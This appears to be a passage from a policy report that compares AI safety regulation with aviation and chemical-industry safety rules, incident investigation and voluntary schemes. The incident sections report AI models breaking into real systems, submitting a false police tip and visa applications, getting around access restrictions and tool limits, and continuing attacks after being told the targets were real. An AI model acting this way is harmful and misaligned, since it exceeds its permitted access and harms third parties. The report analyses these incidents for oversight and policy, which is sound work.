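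The 1987 law instead required a particular device, which the FAA had to certify. Katz and colleagues explain that designers must test a collision avoidance system across a wide range of possible encounters before regulators will accept it. Even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis, because its many rules interact in ways that are hard to predict. By contrast, a Californian developer can change its framework without anyone's approval.

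Some of the time TCAS took therefore went into gathering evidence that it worked. Katz and colleagues calculate that the collision rate for jet transports fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, while traffic grew eightfold, though other improvements also contributed. No law yet requires an AI safeguard that has been tested as thoroughly as TCAS was. AI's lag on this kind of mandate is at least three years and still growing, so it is too early to say whether it will be shorter or longer than TCAS's.

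PSM is a closer match. OSHA (2026) describes its standard as relying on documented management controls instead of specific engineering requirements, and the AI laws work in roughly the same way. But OSHA gave every company the same 14 duties, and companies can't drop the ones they find inconvenient. CRM falls between PSM and TCAS, because airlines designed their own courses but an FAA inspector had to approve them.

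The EU's AI Act is the AI law most like OSHA's PSM rule, because it requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own policies say. Those duties became enforceable in August 2026, a little under three years after Anthropic's first policy. The PSM rule took seven years from when the industry's safety centre was founded. AI was still the fastest on this comparison, though by a smaller margin than California's dates suggest.

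### Counting in model generations

An AI developer may release several new models in the time a legislature takes to pass one bill. Epoch AI counted 17 models that led its index between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but later leaders held the top place for a median of about seven weeks.

We can restate the AI lags using Epoch's scores. GPT-4 still had the highest score, 126, when Anthropic published its policy.

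| Interval | Time | New leaders | Rise in top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First framework to the Seoul pledge | 8 months | 3 | 3 points |
| First framework to Anthropic's stricter safeguards | 20 months | 8 | 21 points |
| First framework to California's law | 24 months | 10 | 24 points |
| First framework to California's compliance date | 27 months | 13 | 29 points |
| EU AI Act's adoption to its enforcement | 26 months | 14 | 34 points |
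| California's law to November 2026 | 13 months | At least 9 | 24 points |

The top score rose by 24 points in the two years before California adopted its law, and by another 24 in the 13 months afterwards. A rise of 24 points is nearly twice the gap in June 2023 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. The latest record is 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November 2026. That is about six points above the value for that date on Epoch's trend line since late 2024. Epoch changed its scoring method in November 2026, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

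Counting leaders overstates the number of real generations. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by a third of a point, well within the margin of error. By OpenAI's main version numbers, only one generation passed between the first framework and California's law, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Whether to count one generation or ten is as debatable as which milestones to use, so the rise in the score is probably the better measure.

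The score measures performance on tests, so a model may gain 20 points without becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a trial from November 2026 in which researchers gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Measurement is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the skills used in AI research. This is a problem for the frameworks too, because most rely on tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

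Aviation changed much more slowly in the years before its mandate, so the legislators of 1987 faced much the same problem as the engineers of 1974. If an airliner flies for about 25 years, the 13 years from the 1974 demonstration to the TCAS law were about half its working life. An airliner bought new in 1974 would have been 19 years old at the final deadline and could still have needed the equipment. The hazard also grew slowly. An eightfold increase in jet traffic over 55 years averages a little under 4% a year, or about 60% over 13 years.

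A model can stay in use after it loses the lead, so its working life can be longer than seven weeks. But even if each model lasted a year, California's two years would be two working lives, compared with half of one for TCAS. Process plants run for decades, so PSM's seven years were a small part of a plant's life. By this measure AI goes from fastest to slowest, and I expect no reasonable choice of dates would change that.

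Periodic checks are also further apart when time is measured in new leading models. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must review their frameworks every year, and Illinois will require a yearly audit. If a new leading model comes out every seven weeks, about seven would appear between reviews. OSHA allows five years between updates of a hazard analysis, but after five years a plant is usually still the same one with some modifications.

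### The pacing problem

Law tends to change more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The result is either an outdated rule that stays in force or a new danger that no rule covers. Thierer (2022) adds that by the time policymakers begin to understand one problem, a more urgent one has often replaced it. He also notes that congressional committees and agencies are still divided by industry, although newer technologies have blurred the boundaries between industries.

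The older cases suggest that updating a rule can be harder than adopting it. OSHA has spent longer considering a revision of its PSM rule than it took to produce the original. Katz and colleagues write that the design of TCAS still reflects the aircraft and traffic of the 1990s, and that it now gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace.

Firms can also use newer technology as a reason to resist a rule. When the FAA proposed to extend TCAS to cargo aircraft, the cargo airlines argued that a more advanced system would prevent collisions better (Aviation Today, 2002). That system was ADS-B, in which each aircraft broadcasts its position. Collision avoidance equipment still has to check those broadcasts by querying the other aircraft's transponder, so waiting for ADS-B to replace TCAS would have left cargo aircraft unprotected for a long time.

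One response to the pacing problem is soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and standards without direct legal force. Marchant concedes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that it is far from perfect but thinks the alternatives for AI are worse. The frameworks and the Seoul pledge fit that advice. But the oil industry also had a recommended practice before the PSM rules, and the FAA had a voluntary training programme before the CRM rules. Soft law is therefore common in slower industries too, and its use does little to distinguish AI from them.

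California combined the two approaches by making a developer's own document binding while letting the developer revise it. This lets the requirements change as fast as the models do, which neither OSHA nor the FAA managed. The requirements can also weaken just as fast, as Zhu's comparison of framework versions showed. If New York's new office uses its power to write further rules, it could keep the requirements up to date without leaving every revision to the companies.

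## Did accidents drive the changes?

Accidents probably led the United States to mandate TCAS and PSM sooner. They had less effect on the timing of the CRM rule, and HAZOP spread without a mandate. California adopted its AI law in 2025 without a disaster prompting it.

### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws officials' attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how the idea fits into Kingdon's theory of lawmaking. Kingdon distinguished the problems competing for attention, the policies specialists offer as solutions, and the politics of the day, such as who governs and what the public wants. When a problem has officials' attention, a solution is available and the politics are favorable, the solution's supporters have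 a short time to get it adopted. A solution may therefore exist for years before a disaster gives politicians a reason to want it.

Birkland, another political scientist, thought Kingdon's definition was too broad. Birkland's definition covers events that are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or community, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will get.

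Attention doesn't always lead to a new law. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain that debate. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings get a lot of attention but seldom change policy. By contrast, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that one accident is rarely enough, and that change tends to follow repeated experience of the same problem.

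The book *Policy Shock* compares how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments tightened standards or reorganised their agencies, while others took cosmetic measures that hid their inaction. Countries can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

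### A test for cause

The simplest argument that accidents cause mandates is that mandates usually come shortly after a disaster. This is weak evidence in an industry where disasters are common. OSHA gave death tolls for four large American chemical accidents between 1983 and 1990, or one every two years. If accidents happened at random at that rate, there would be about a 78% chance of at least one in any three-year period (1 − e<sup>−1.5</sup>). Most new rules would therefore come within three years after a disaster even if disasters had no effect on rules.

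A safety law can follow an accident closely without having been prompted by it. Britain's Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act on 31 July 1974, eight weeks after the Flixborough explosion, but the government had introduced the bill before the explosion, and it was based on a report from 1972.

A better test is to look at what came before the accident. If the remedy already existed, the accident may explain why it became mandatory but not why it was invented. If similar accidents had happened earlier without producing a rule, something besides the accident must have changed. If officials were already working to a timetable, an accident that influenced them should have made them move faster.

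The next table applies the first two questions to ten accidents from the histories of the four practices.

| Accident | Was a remedy ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | No | No TCAS mandate for 31 years |
| San Diego, 1978 | In development | The FAA expanded its programme |
| Cerritos, 1986 | Nearly; standards existed and trials were under way | Congress required TCAS II after 16 months |
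| Portland, 1978 | Barely; KLM had begun training | CRM rule after 17 years |
| Northwest crash, 1987 | Yes; United had taught CRM for six years | CRM rule after eight years |
| Flixborough, 1974 | Yes; ICI's method had just appeared in print | European law on major hazards after eight years, but no HAZOP mandate |
| Bhopal, 1984 | In part | State laws from 1986, federal rule after seven years |
| Phillips, 1989 | Mostly | OSHA's proposal after nine months, final rule after 28 |
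| Chevron Richmond, 2012 | Yes; Britain already used safety cases | Stricter Californian refinery rules in 2017, no federal change |
| West, Texas, 2013 | Yes; OSHA could have added the chemical to its list | No new PSM rule after 13 years |

Only two of these accidents, Cerritos and Phillips, were followed by a national mandate within three years. In both cases officials had already done much of the technical work, and Congress set a deadline. Remedies also existed for the problems behind the Northwest crash and the West explosion, but no national mandate followed within three years. The list leaves out accidents that people have forgotten because nothing came of them, so it probably makes accidents look more influential than they are.

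### Cause or acceleration?

The strongest evidence that an accident drove the adoption of TCAS is that the law requiring it came after the Cerritos collision. Engineers had already worked on the system for more than a decade, so the collision did not cause its invention. But it may have caused the mandate. TCAS, unlike its rivals, could have spread without one, so Congress might have left the decision to the airlines for years if Cerritos had not created pressure to act.

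The collision probably influenced the content of the law too. The private plane at Cerritos had a transponder that did not report altitude, which helps explain why Congress dealt with altitude reporting in the same act. Acting quickly after the accident also had a drawback, because Congress set an installation deadline that it had to relax two years later.

No workable cockpit device existed in 1956, so the Grand Canyon collision instead helped lead Congress to create the FAA in 1958 and spend more on air traffic control. Accidents tend to speed the adoption of whichever remedy is available, even if another would eventually work better.

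The third question is most useful for PSM. OSHA was already working towards a rule when the Phillips plant exploded, and about a year later Congress gave it a deadline. The explosion seems to have sped up the rule. Without it, OSHA might still have finished its proposal around 1990, but Congress would have been much less likely to set a deadline.

The FAA started its human factors programme eight months before the Northwest crash and issued its CRM rule eight years after the crash. No single accident visibly changed that schedule, but repeated accidents strengthened the NTSB's case for training, which fits the research that DeLeo and colleagues describe. The adoption of HAZOP depended even less on disasters because companies had financial reasons to use it.

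Overall, accidents seem to have sped up existing work in these cases rather than created new rules from nothing. The TCAS mandate is the most likely exception. The comparison covers only four practices, all of which succeeded, so it provides little evidence about how often an accident leads people to adopt an idea that would otherwise have failed.

### How an accident becomes a recommendation

A regulator can't tell from a crash alone what to require. Somebody has to collect the evidence, explain the cause and keep asking for a remedy after public interest fades.

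The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. It began work in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975. This independence matters because the department includes the FAA, whose own rules or air traffic controllers may have contributed to a crash. The board can enter accident sites, examine wreckage and subpoena witnesses and documents. It publishes its findings, but courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions.

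The NTSB makes safety recommendations but cannot issue rules. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department and explain any rejections. The board then publicly grades the response.

This pressure did not always bring quick action, as one recommendation on charter flights shows. In October 2002 a charter plane crashed near Eveleth, Minnesota, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven other people. In December 2003 the NTSB asked the FAA to require CRM training for charter flights with two pilots. The FAA planned to propose a rule in fiscal year 2005, then by mid-2007, and then by the end of 2008. By that stage the board had graded the FAA's response "unacceptable". The proposal appeared in May 2009, more than five years after the recommendation, even though a senator had died and tracking had made the delay easy to see.

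The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is modelled on the NTSB. Congress created it in the same 1990 amendments that ordered the PSM rule, but it did not begin work until January 1998. It can enter plants and subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine companies or issue safety standards. OSHA and EPA must respond to its recommendations within 180 days but don't have to accept them, as the Richmond row in the table suggests.

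Accident investigations can only help prevent later accidents. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 in response to that failure. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of mistakes and dangerous situations to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names and warn the FAA and the industry about hazards. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

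Near misses can also reveal modest improvements that accidents are too rare to show. The FAA linked only 17 airline accidents to poor coordination, too few to detect such a change. With 1,700 near-miss reports, random variation in the total would be only about 2%. But reporting is voluntary, so a rising total can mean that pilots have become more honest about near misses rather than less careful.

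### Who has to report AI incidents?

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, steals them or changes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
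- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state may keep the reports confidential and will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027. Only the last category requires a developer to report something like a near miss. Under the first category, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of its model's weights unless somebody is hurt.

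The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty on developers of the most advanced models, who must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights and major disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice have two days to make a first report of serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

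Public databases cover a wider range of incidents but depend mainly on what journalists and companies have already disclosed. The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that uses AI to summarise the news. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026. Eight days after the entry's date, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. Researchers can use such databases to find cases, but not to establish how many there are.

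Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to compel developers to provide evidence. Nobody has equivalent powers over AI in the United States. California's attorney general can subpoena a company to prove a suspected violation of state law, whereas the NTSB investigates even when nobody has broken a rule. Outside experts usually depend on the developer's consent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes independent audits, with extra reviews after serious incidents.

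The federal government has begun to ask AI companies for reports without requiring them by law. In September, Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*) reported that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Two weeks later, a new White House task force told the companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behaviour by their models. The task force acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

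The task force is also planning a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. In Birkland's terms, the visa incident has changed the agenda but not yet the policy.

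### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model filled in and submitted the form as if it might have information about a real case.

The police learned of this 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The harm was therefore small, but a more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

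Anthropic published the case two days after telling the police, as part of a wider report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token
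- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and said it was changing its training.

California's and the EU's laws probably would not have required Anthropic to report the false tip, because nobody was hurt and a message in a spam folder is not serious damage. In aviation, a similar incident would be the kind of minor event that suits ASRS.

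A stricter definition of an incident would not have prevented the delay, because California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that rarely checks its records can take months to find something and still report it on time. A plane crash is obvious to everyone nearby, but the police did not know an AI had written to them, so they could not have raised the alarm themselves.

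Anthropic's more serious security incidents show how much finding an incident depends on the search. In July 2026 the company reported that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (written records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some relevant transcripts. The company found the fourth case in August, about seven months after it happened, while collecting records for METR to review.

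It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, or roughly 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Few industries keep such detailed records of what their products do, so AI investigators might have enough evidence if they could get access to it. But here the company chose what to search and used its own model to review the transcripts.

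Good investigators can also test a possible excuse for a failure. A belief that they were in a simulation might have explained the models' behaviour, so Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though the model acknowledged a greater chance of causing real harm. This result is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own product, but readers still have to trust the company to publish other unfavourable results.

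Government testers can be involved in incidents too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. An independent report followed in October, alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. The institute was right to publish, but it was investigating a test it had designed. Congress tried to remove this kind of conflict when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation.

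Public reports can also make honest companies look worse than careless ones. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of records will find more incidents than one that searches none, so it would look less safe in a simple count. ASRS avoids some of this by removing names. Anthropic also left most names out of its October report, partly at the affected organisations' request, but no neutral body like NASA held the complete version.

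### Harms that do not look like a crash

Many possible harms from AI don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. If chatbots gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, the damage would appear gradually in health statistics, if at all. DeLeo and colleagues found that even COVID-19 did not fit the classic definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. It still profoundly affected what Congress and the media discussed, so a slow disaster can get attention. But by the time of the study, governments had learned little from the pandemic that they could apply to similar hazards.

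People may also disagree about the cause. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The developer can blame the criminals, the hospital can blame the company that wrote its software, and that company can say the hospital failed to install an update. Investigators at Flixborough could examine the broken pipe, but in this case the only record of what the model contributed may be on the developer's servers, or on the criminals' own machine if they downloaded the model's weights.

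When somebody causes harm deliberately, officials may concentrate on catching that person instead of changing the technology. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate and still led to major changes in aviation security around the world. But they were also sudden, visible and concentrated, and few people disputed how the attackers had used the aircraft. A large cyberattack obviously linked to one AI model might have a similar effect, but thousands of small frauds probably would not.

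### The case for acting first

A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, so aviation could improve by learning from one crash after another. That approach is much less acceptable if the first disaster could be far larger, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help. The four histories also give a practical reason to prepare, because accidents tend to promote whichever remedy is ready. A government without one may adopt something weak or badly designed while the public is still paying attention.

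The main objection to writing AI safety rules before an accident is that nobody yet knows which safeguards prevent disasters, so early rules could make companies spend money on the wrong ones. But waiting for an accident doesn't guarantee better rules. DeLeo and colleagues point out that a law passed after a disaster is not evidence that anybody learned from it, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

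The objection is also much weaker against duties to report incidents, keep records and cooperate with investigators. These duties don't require anyone to know in advance which safeguard works, and the reports would help people find out. But the duties can take a long time to set up. Congress told the CSB in 1990 to require companies to report chemical releases, and the board issued that rule in 2020, after a court ordered it to.

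## Did regulators lead or follow?

The FAA spent 16 years developing and testing collision avoidance before Congress made TCAS compulsory. OSHA took up process safety management only after the oil and chemical industries had written a good deal of guidance. A regulator can pay for development, issue guidance, turn industry practice into rules, and enforce those rules. The same agency may lead in one of these roles and follow in another.

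| Practice | Development | First guidance or standard | Binding rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Mainly the FAA | RTCA, a committee of government and industry | Congress ordered it and the FAA wrote the details | FAA |
| CRM | Airlines, with research from NASA | FAA | FAA | FAA inspectors approve each course |
| HAZOP | ICI | Chemical Industries Association | None; OSHA accepts it as one method | None for HAZOP itself |
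| PSM | Companies | Trade and professional bodies | OSHA, with a deadline from Congress | OSHA |
| AI frameworks | Developers, using METR's idea | Companies and governments in Seoul | The EU and three American states | EU AI Office and state officials |

Public money mattered most for collision avoidance, because companies had little reason to finance systems that were nearly useless to the first buyer. ICI, by contrast, could recover the cost of HAZOP in its own plants. AI safeguards fall in between, because a developer gains from a filter that spares it bad publicity, but most of the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to other people.

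### What statutory deadlines changed

The FAA proposed requiring TCAS four months before Congress passed the law mandating it. The proposal gave airlines three years from the final rule, which came in January 1989, so the deadline would have been January 1992, almost the same as the statute's 30 December 1991.

Congress may still have prevented a delay. Without the statute, the FAA could have taken longer over the rule or given way to the objectors, who most often asked for five years. The extended deadline of 30 December 1993 gave them almost that long, since five years from the final rule would have been January 1994.

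Deadlines from Congress also didn't clearly make agencies finish their rules faster. With deadlines, the FAA took about 17 months to go from proposal to final rule on TCAS, and OSHA took 19 on PSM. Congress set no deadline for CRM, and the FAA took 12 months on the rule for airlines and 20 on the one for charter flights.

The long delays came before the agencies proposed rules. The NTSB first asked for CRM training for charter crews in 1980, and the FAA proposed a rule 29 years later. OSHA has been considering changes to the PSM rule since 2013 but has not proposed any. Both agencies were free to put the work off. A statute limits that freedom but does not remove it. Congress wanted TCAS installed in cargo aircraft by a set date, and the FAA issued its rule three months after that date.

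### Could industry have done it alone?

The largest firms often adopted these practices without being legally required to. Smaller ones mostly did not, as the FAA found with charter operators. OSHA found no industry that fully met its proposed PSM requirements. Some of the protection TCAS provided also depended on private pilots installing altitude-reporting equipment, which they had little reason to pay for because it mainly helped airliners avoid them.

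Responsible Care, a voluntary scheme in the American chemical industry, offers a more direct test. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, after Bhopal and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have appeared in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or unable to control themselves.

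Every member of the association had to adopt the scheme. Its six codes, one of them on process safety, contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide how and by how much, so in theory it could have complied by using less office paper. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

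King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of the scheme with non-members, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. It covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

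King and Lenox weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency response. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated the weighted total that a plant of a given size and type would normally release. A plant scored better than its peers if it released less than this estimate and worse if it released more.

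Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly relative to their peers than non-members did. After 1990, the rest of the industry began improving faster, while members continued at roughly the same pace as before. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and the association could have presented that as a success if nobody had compared the two groups.

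Two likely reasons are adverse selection and moral hazard, which *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses along with free riding. Adverse selection means the firms with most to hide have most to gain from joining. Moral hazard means a firm may relax once membership has made it look responsible. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, where every firm benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it pays to improve its own plants.

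The study does not prove that the scheme made its members worse. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak, however, because few firms joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, and emissions are a poor measure of explosion risk. But the scheme was meant to make members improve faster, and they did not do so in any of the tests.

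AI frameworks resemble early Responsible Care in that each company mostly sets its own targets and judges its own progress. However, the AI companies with the most to hide seem less likely to adopt one. Several leading developers have published no framework, perhaps because publishing one would attract more scrutiny than it would deflect.

### When voluntary schemes work

Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. American utilities run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox report the political scientist Joseph Rees's conclusion that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. They explain that it had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that regulation limited competition among those members. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".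 The institute has twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic than King and Lenox. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can be an important part of governing frontier AI because such initiatives use the companies' own expertise and resources. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulators' documents, incident statistics and case histories. Five of their recommendations are for industry groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators.

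The two accounts can be reconciled. Aviation and nuclear power both had strong regulators, so their voluntary schemes added to the law instead of replacing it. For instance, NASA's confidential reporting scheme for pilots depends on the FAA's agreement to waive penalties, which matters only because the FAA has the power to impose them.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names three features of schemes that work: regulators or campaigners threaten members that fall short, impartial outsiders check compliance, and members have a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care later moved in this direction by adding compulsory compliance and audits, according to Basta in a trade magazine.

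The dozen frontier AI companies can coordinate more easily than 1,500 could, but they compete fiercely, and the outside threat in the United States has been weak. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, describing fears about AI as "becoming a panic". On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

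Antitrust law is a further obstacle because it often prevents competitors from punishing one another for breaking a shared agreement. This is one reason Responsible Care had no penalties for members that broke its rules. AI companies have asked for a change in the law, and Saunders writes that Congress had already drafted a bill but was voting that week on data centres' power costs instead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks market pressure can help spread safety practices. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. This is plausible for measures that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply. It probably does much less to spread expensive ones, and Anthropic itself weakened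 its framework in February 2026 partly because its competitors had not made similar promises.

### Do early rules freeze the wrong methods?

One objection to regulating early is that a rule locks in methods before anyone knows whether they are good. OSHA made this point about equipment rules after its 1985 chemical inspections. For AI, the methods are still unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for describing the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors the system would depend on.

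A performance-based rule reduces this problem by letting companies change their methods as knowledge improves. A company covered by PSM can adopt a better kind of hazard analysis without waiting for OSHA. But the scope of such a rule can still become outdated, and a company's choice of method doesn't change which chemicals the rule covers. The chemical that exploded in West, Texas, in 2013 was not on OSHA's list.

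Staged deadlines, like those for TCAS and OSHA's hazard analyses, can expose faults before everyone has to comply, and they give an industry time to find skilled people. Illinois is also phasing in its AI law. A first stage is useful as a trial only if somebody studies the results and has the power to change the rule.

Immature methods can also be an argument for a cruder rule. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects any decision to block a particular model to involve contested judgements because risk assessment is still immature. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, Lifland (2026) therefore prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could probably check a cap more easily than a claim that a model is safe, much as it was easier to count hours of CRM training than to judge the quality of a course.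 However, a cap would also restrict harmless research.

### Do they favour incumbents?

Sacks has accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks argues that the proposed duties are fixed costs, which a large developer with a single family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

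The arithmetic supports Sacks on the first point. If audits and risk assessments cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 25% for one with sales of $20 million. Whether the small company has to pay depends on where the law sets its threshold. The older rules often exempted smaller operations or gave them lighter duties, such as requiring only a simpler version of TCAS on small airliners.

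Exemptions also carry risks. CRM training became compulsory for charter pilots 15 years later than for airline pilots. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller AI models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies as they use more computing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes Sacks's earlier complaint about a draft bill written by Anthropic. The draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A start-up that uses a tenth of that amount today and doubles its computing every year would cross the threshold in a little over three years.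 This is a good reason to let an agency raise the threshold, but a weaker reason to have no rule.

### What AI regulators can do

Three government bodies do most of the official work on frontier models in Europe, the United States and Britain, but only the European one is a full regulator.

| Body | Access to models | Power over developers | Work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and examine models | Can order corrections and impose fines | Sent its first formal requests in August and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
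| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with each developer | Cannot compel testing or block a release | Extended its agreements from two developers to five |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with each developer | Cannot compel testing or block a release | Tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reported what went wrong |

The American and British bodies are more like the FAA of the 1970s than like OSHA, because they try out methods before any law requires them. Unlike the FAA, though, they cannot follow their research with a rule. If a developer refuses a test, they can do little except say so.

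The AI Office can demand information, but it also needs enough skilled staff to judge what it receives. OSHA had legal powers too, but it did not inspect BP's Texas City refinery thoroughly before the explosion.

### The proposals before Congress
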